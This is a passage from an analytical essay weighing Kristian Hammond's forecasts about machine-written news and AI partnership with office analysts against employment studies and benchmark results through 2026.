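The Pulitzer deadline passed first, in September 2016. No computer program had won by then, and none has won since, though software has helped people win. The Pulitzer board first required entrants to disclose their use of AI for the 2024 prizes, when five of the 45 finalists did so, according to Ethics and Journalism's *Journalism Prize Groups Mull How Use of AI Should Influence Their Decisions* (2024). In 2026, five winners and three other finalists disclosed using it, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. They mainly used AI to search large sets of documents. The *Minnesota Star Tribune* used ChatGPT to translate a diary written in imitation Cyrillic and then asked language experts to check the result.

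The Pulitzer rules would make it awkward for a program to win, though they don't quite forbid it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Journalism Submission Guidelines, Requirements and FAQs* asks entrants to describe any AI tools they used, and photographers must attest that they used none. The Plan of Award has no clause on machine authors, but in every category except public service the board recognises "the work of individuals where possible". Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, has said that AI might not be appropriate for writing and editing work that could be considered for a prize. A program good enough to win might therefore not get the prize, so the absence of a winner is no longer a reliable test of what machines can write.

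The 90 percent forecast's deadlines of 2025 and the mid-2020s have passed, as has the latest date in Latar's version. If news means what newspapers publish, the forecast failed on all three. The fifteen years from Hammond's blog post end this month, December 2026, and the machine-written share of newspapers will not rise from about a fifth to nine-tenths in a few weeks. The 2012 version runs until 2027. The *Guardian*'s deadline of 2030 and The Next Web's of 2031 are also still open, though the 2031 date may not be reliable.

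Language models can already write most kinds of article, so what newspapers do by 2030 depends more on what publishers want and readers accept than on what software can do. For machines to write 90 percent of the news while reporters kept writing as many stories as they did in summer 2025, newspapers would have to publish about nine times as many stories in total, with machines writing nearly all of the extra ones. If newspapers published no more than they do now, reporters would write about one-ninth as many stories as they did that summer.

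## Analysts and other office workers

Hammond reassured reporters mainly by arguing that software would write stories nobody was writing. That argument applies poorly to offices, because analysts and account managers were often already writing the reports that Quill could write. In *The Future of Work*, an opinion piece for The Mark News, Hammond addressed this kind of work directly and conceded much more about jobs than he had in the interviews about journalism.

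### Jobs and work

Hammond begins with three views of how intelligent machines will affect employment. Some people think such machines are too far off to worry about. Hammond jokes that these people also think no one will ever buy books online. Others expect machines to take over more and more jobs, steadily reducing the need for people while productivity rises, even if some new jobs appear. A third group thinks machines will extend what people can do, so few jobs will disappear and people will simply use more tools.

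The last of these is close to what Hammond had been telling journalists. Hammond grants that all three have merits but sets them aside because they are predictions about jobs, meaning posts that employers pay people to fill. Hammond would rather ask about work, meaning what people do all day, including how they deal with machines that could one day match or exceed their intelligence. Hammond prefers this question because people design the machines and so can decide what the relationship will be like. Hammond recommends a "partnership" in which person and machine each do what they do best and produce something better than either could alone.

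Whether analysts keep their jobs is a separate question from whether their work becomes duller or more interesting. Work can become more interesting even as an office cuts half its staff. For anyone worried about being laid off, the question about jobs is the urgent one, and an account of good work doesn't answer it.

### The analyst's sentence

Hammond's example of partnership is a daily report on energy shares. Software follows the market and writes that the energy sector beat it by 142 basis points, or 1.42 percentage points. It also covers individual companies, reporting that shares with the ticker EVSP gained 207 basis points relative to the sector, that trading was 48 percent heavier than usual, and that the price had risen 8.6 percent over the week. The software can calculate all of this from structured data, much as it found the change of lead in a baseball game. Hammond estimated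 that it would take less than a second, while a person would take a couple of hours and be more likely to make a mistake.

An analyst then adds one sentence saying that the rise seems to come from higher oil prices and the company's cost-cutting over the previous 18 months. The software could not detect either factor. Hammond concludes that machines will do very well with masses of data, and that people will continue to do well with context, history and how ideas relate to events.

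That sentence is the only part a person contributed, and it is an informed guess. Eighteen months of cost-cutting doesn't by itself explain why the price rose in one particular week, and higher oil prices would have helped other energy companies too. A client would probably still want the sentence, because an unexplained rise of 8.6 percent is little help in deciding whether to buy. But the person is supplying plausible background, and that work has turned out to be less safe from automation than it seemed.

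Hammond says a machine can be a partner only if it can always answer the question "And why do you think that?" in ordinary language. He compares a system that gives answers without reasons to a passive-aggressive colleague. Software built like Quill could in principle meet this condition for its own claims. If a client asked why it called the day good for energy, it could give the sector's return, the market's return and the rule someone had set for comparing them, but it could not explain why EVSP rose. A language model will readily answer both questions, but it produces the explanation in the same way as the original answer, so the reason it gives may be convincing without being the one that led to the answer.

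### "Fewer people to do more work"

Hammond predicts in the essay that "we are certainly going to need fewer people to do more work". Hammond writes that either jobs will disappear, or societies will adopt shorter working weeks, or they will replace nine-to-five jobs with on-demand work by the task. Which of these happens will depend less on the technology than on social and political conditions.

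The stock report shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank has eight analysts, and each spends two hours every morning writing a report on one sector. If software drafts all eight reports and an analyst needs 15 minutes to add the background to each, the morning's writing falls from 16 hours to two. The bank could employ fewer analysts, shorten everyone's day or order more reports, though filling the original 16 hours would take 64 reports. In each case, the analysts who stay would have the partnership with software that Hammond recommends.

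This means Hammond is claiming much less than "AI does not replace people". Partnership describes how the remaining people will work, but not how many of them there will be. The software can augment the analysts who remain and still replace the ones who left. Hammond's prediction is closest to the second of the three views, that the need for people steadily falls. He moves past this view quickly, calling it "just a tweak" on the debate about jobs.

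Hammond was still a co-founder of a company that sold such software, and business customers may have been happier than newsrooms to hear that they would need fewer people. The prediction is nonetheless more candid than the assurances to journalists. Its political weakness is that a shorter week at the same pay requires an employer, a union or a government to insist on it, and Hammond proposes no way to make that happen. On-demand work might leave people with less security. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that policymakers have in the past failed to protect, retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots or foreign trade took their jobs.

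### Machines smarter than people

Hammond ends the essay by arguing that partnerships will produce the best results, "which means that we will always be part of the equation". This follows only if people still have something to add and employers are willing to pay for the best result when a report without the analyst's sentence costs almost nothing.

Hammond's view of machines makes the second assumption doubtful. In *Innovation Hub*, an interview for the business and technology site Xconomy, Miller asked whether art and television made by computers were a worry. Hammond replied that building AI was like having children, whom parents want to be smarter, more successful and more creative than themselves. Hammond also said that a machine could learn irony much as people do, and that creativity "can be taught". On this account, intelligence comes from a large number of simple rules, like the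 ones that make someone a good baseball umpire. If that is right, a machine could also learn the analyst's feel for context and history, and Hammond gives no reason why it couldn't.

Perhaps "always" is meant as an aim. Much of the essay is about what people should build, and its last paragraph begins "If we craft that world". People could decide to keep a person in the process even when the machine could work without one, and some rules already have that effect, such as the regulations Tawil mentions that protect licensed professionals. The position is defensible, but it depends on somebody making and enforcing that decision. It gives a bank's analysts no reason to think the market will keep them employed.

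### Hammond's position since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Hammond placed more emphasis on what language models could not do. Northwestern Engineering's *How ChatGPT Could Impact Law and Legal Services Delivery* (2023) quotes Hammond telling a panel that January that ChatGPT "may never be capable of genuine reasoning". Hammond thought it would do well where conventional wisdom was enough, but might not be suited to working out how changing one clause would affect a whole contract. Later that year, in Northwestern Engineering's *As Technology like ChatGPT Evolves, Considering the Implications for Northwestern*, Hammond said that training a model on a firm's contracts would not work because the model "doesn't know how to reason like a lawyer".

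Hammond also expected new kinds of work. At the January panel he predicted a role for "prompt engineers", people who know a field well enough to steer a model in it. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Meeting the Changing AI Challenge*, he thought organisations would also need people to build language models, control them and fit them into existing systems. He did not estimate how many such jobs there would be, or compare that number with the number of jobs at risk.

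Hammond, a professor, makes a similar argument about teaching to the one about the stock report. In Northwestern Engineering's *The Future of AI-Enhanced Education*, Hammond calls giving the same lecture again and again dehumanising and says "We can get rid of that". Teachers would spend the time discussing ideas with students, and the technology should "amplify rather than replace thought", for instance by asking questions and commenting on work. Hammond thinks this would make teachers more valuable, and it may. But Hammond also expects it to give professors a far greater reach, and if each can teach many more students, a university may need fewer of them.

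Morris's profile from the autumn of 2025 describes Hammond, in the magazine's words, as cautiously optimistic that AI "can be our partner — not replacement". Hammond himself says people should think of intelligent tools "as partners that make us smarter", and does not mention replacement there. Morris, not Hammond, also lists the theft of jobs among the "dramatic potentialities" that have held the public's attention while everyday harms went on. In Northwestern Engineering's *Shaping Careers Thanks to MSAI*, Hammond speaks of engineers who can use AI to "augment and partner with human workers". He neither repeats nor withdraws the concession about fewer people in any of these interviews.

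Hammond told Morris that chatbots "aren't reasoning" and "just hold words together", but worried more about their effect on the people using them: "taking away our ability to reason and think — that's horrible for humanity". As an example, Hammond described a birthday trip to New Orleans in March 2025. Hammond read on an AI search engine that the moon would cover 82 percent of the sun that afternoon and was delighted, then realised that such an eclipse would have been on the news. The result described the previous year's eclipse, but someone less inclined to question it would have believed it.

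Hammond also worries about smaller habits. In Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024), Hammond describes people accepting the replies their phones suggest until they make fewer decisions of their own and communicate more uniformly. Hammond says AI should be like "another smart person in the room" who joins the conversation without dominating it. Hammond had assured Miller that being surrounded by smarter things "doesn't diminish us", but by 2024 was warning that badly deployed AI could leave people "substantially diminished".

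Some evidence supports the worry. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports that the workers thought critically mainly to check the quality of the output, for example against outside sources. The researchers concluded that AI can reduce people's engagement with their work and could weaken their ability to solve problems independently. But the workers were reporting on their own effort, and a single survey can't show anyone losing a skill over time. On uniformity, *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study in which AI helped weaker writers produce better stories that were also much more alike.

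If Hammond is right about this, analysts who work in partnership with a machine may lose some of the judgement they are there to supply, because they rely on the machine every day.

### What machines can add in 2026

A language model with a search engine can now look up the oil price, find what the company has announced about its costs and write the analyst's explanation, including the cautious "seems". It can't look up what nobody has written down, such as how the finance chief sounded on the phone or what a particular client is nervous about.

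GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a wider range of office work. According to Tawil, OpenAI's economists took 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the American economy, including financial analysts, and turned their most time-consuming tasks into 1,320 test tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and graded the tasks, which took about seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, the judges preferred GPT-5.4's work to a human expert's, or called it a tie, 83 percent of the time. OpenAI released that model in March 2026 and has released stronger ones since.

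The judges compared finished work on tasks that someone had already defined. An analyst also has to find out what a client wants and notice when the client has asked the wrong question. In the other 17 percent of cases the human's work was better, so a bank would need someone who could tell which cases those were. This is a kind of partnership, but one person can check the output of several machines. Tawil gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one employee who watches over them.

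Tawil also cites research in which models outperformed people on legal and medical tasks. Whether the models are "reasoning" depends partly on what the word means, and Hammond may have a point about how they work. But the claim is out of date as a guide to which office tasks still need a person.

Experiments on people working with AI give Hammond better support. In a trial at Procter & Gamble, Tawil reports, individual employees with AI solved product problems as well as whole teams without it. This is partnership in Hammond's sense, but it also means fewer people doing the same work. At a large call centre, according to SIEPR, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by 30 percent among the newest and least skilled staff. The most skilled gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Here the AI supplied the experience that beginners lacked, whereas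 in the stock report the person brought it. In a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, the less skilled earned less with an AI adviser than without it because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses, while the better ones picked out what was useful. Their judgement still mattered, but having a person involved did not ensure good judgement.

### White-collar employment so far

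A large study linked to Hammond's university, Northwestern, predates the spread of language models. *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn’t Have to Drown Workers* (2025), from Kellogg Insight at Northwestern's business school, describes how Menaka Hampole, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles to follow American jobs from 2014 to 2023. They also used the profiles to identify what firms used AI for. One J.P. Morgan employee, for instance, mentioned forecasting risk and fraud in lending. The researchers compared these uses with a database of the tasks in each occupation, and counted a task as exposed if AI was already doing something similar. Credit analysts and financial specialists were among the most exposed.

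Demand fell for the more exposed jobs, but firms that used AI heavily grew and hired more people. People whose jobs mixed exposed and unexposed tasks could also move towards the unexposed ones, much as Hammond's analyst moves from the figures to the background. Together these offset the fall, and the net effect on employment was close to zero. The effect was negative for business and financial occupations, whose share of all jobs fell by 1.9 percent over five years. A group that started with 10 percent of jobs would have ended with about 9.8 percent.

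This is the best evidence for Hammond's optimism about office work, but it ends about a year after ChatGPT's release. Seegmiller, who had saved several hours of coding by using AI, gave writing papers as an example of how to use the extra time. Language models can now help write papers too, so workers may have fewer unexposed tasks to move to.

The most worrying findings concern the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment by age and occupation since ChatGPT's release. In the November 2025 version of their paper, according to Tawil, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. By the August 2026 revision the gap had widened to 19 percent, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarised the overall result as "No Widespread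 Displacement". Firms can create such a gap simply by hiring fewer beginners, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs.

AI may not be the main cause of the decline in entry-level employment. SIEPR notes that American interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and that two studies found hiring in occupations exposed to AI was already falling by then. Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes beginners harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such effects, the decline became notable only in 2024. By then the models were better and more firms were using them, so AI is a more plausible cause from that point. The clearest declines were among software developers and customer service staff, so the study is only indirect evidence about analysts.

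SIEPR finds little sign of job losses from AI across the whole workforce. Since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Only 5 percent of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. These averages could hide job losses among beginners, who often do the routine research and writing that AI now does. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Human resources executives also see more merged roles and avoided hiring than layoffs as a result of AI. If banks stop hiring people to write simple reports, they may later have too few analysts with the experience to improve on AI's reports.

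It is also early, since the Census Bureau estimates that only about 20 percent of American firms use AI. So far there is little sign of Hammond's gentler alternative, a shorter working week. A large Danish study, cited by SIEPR, linked workers' use of AI to their firms' records and found that AI had changed how people divided their time between tasks but had not yet changed their hours, their earnings or whether they had a job.
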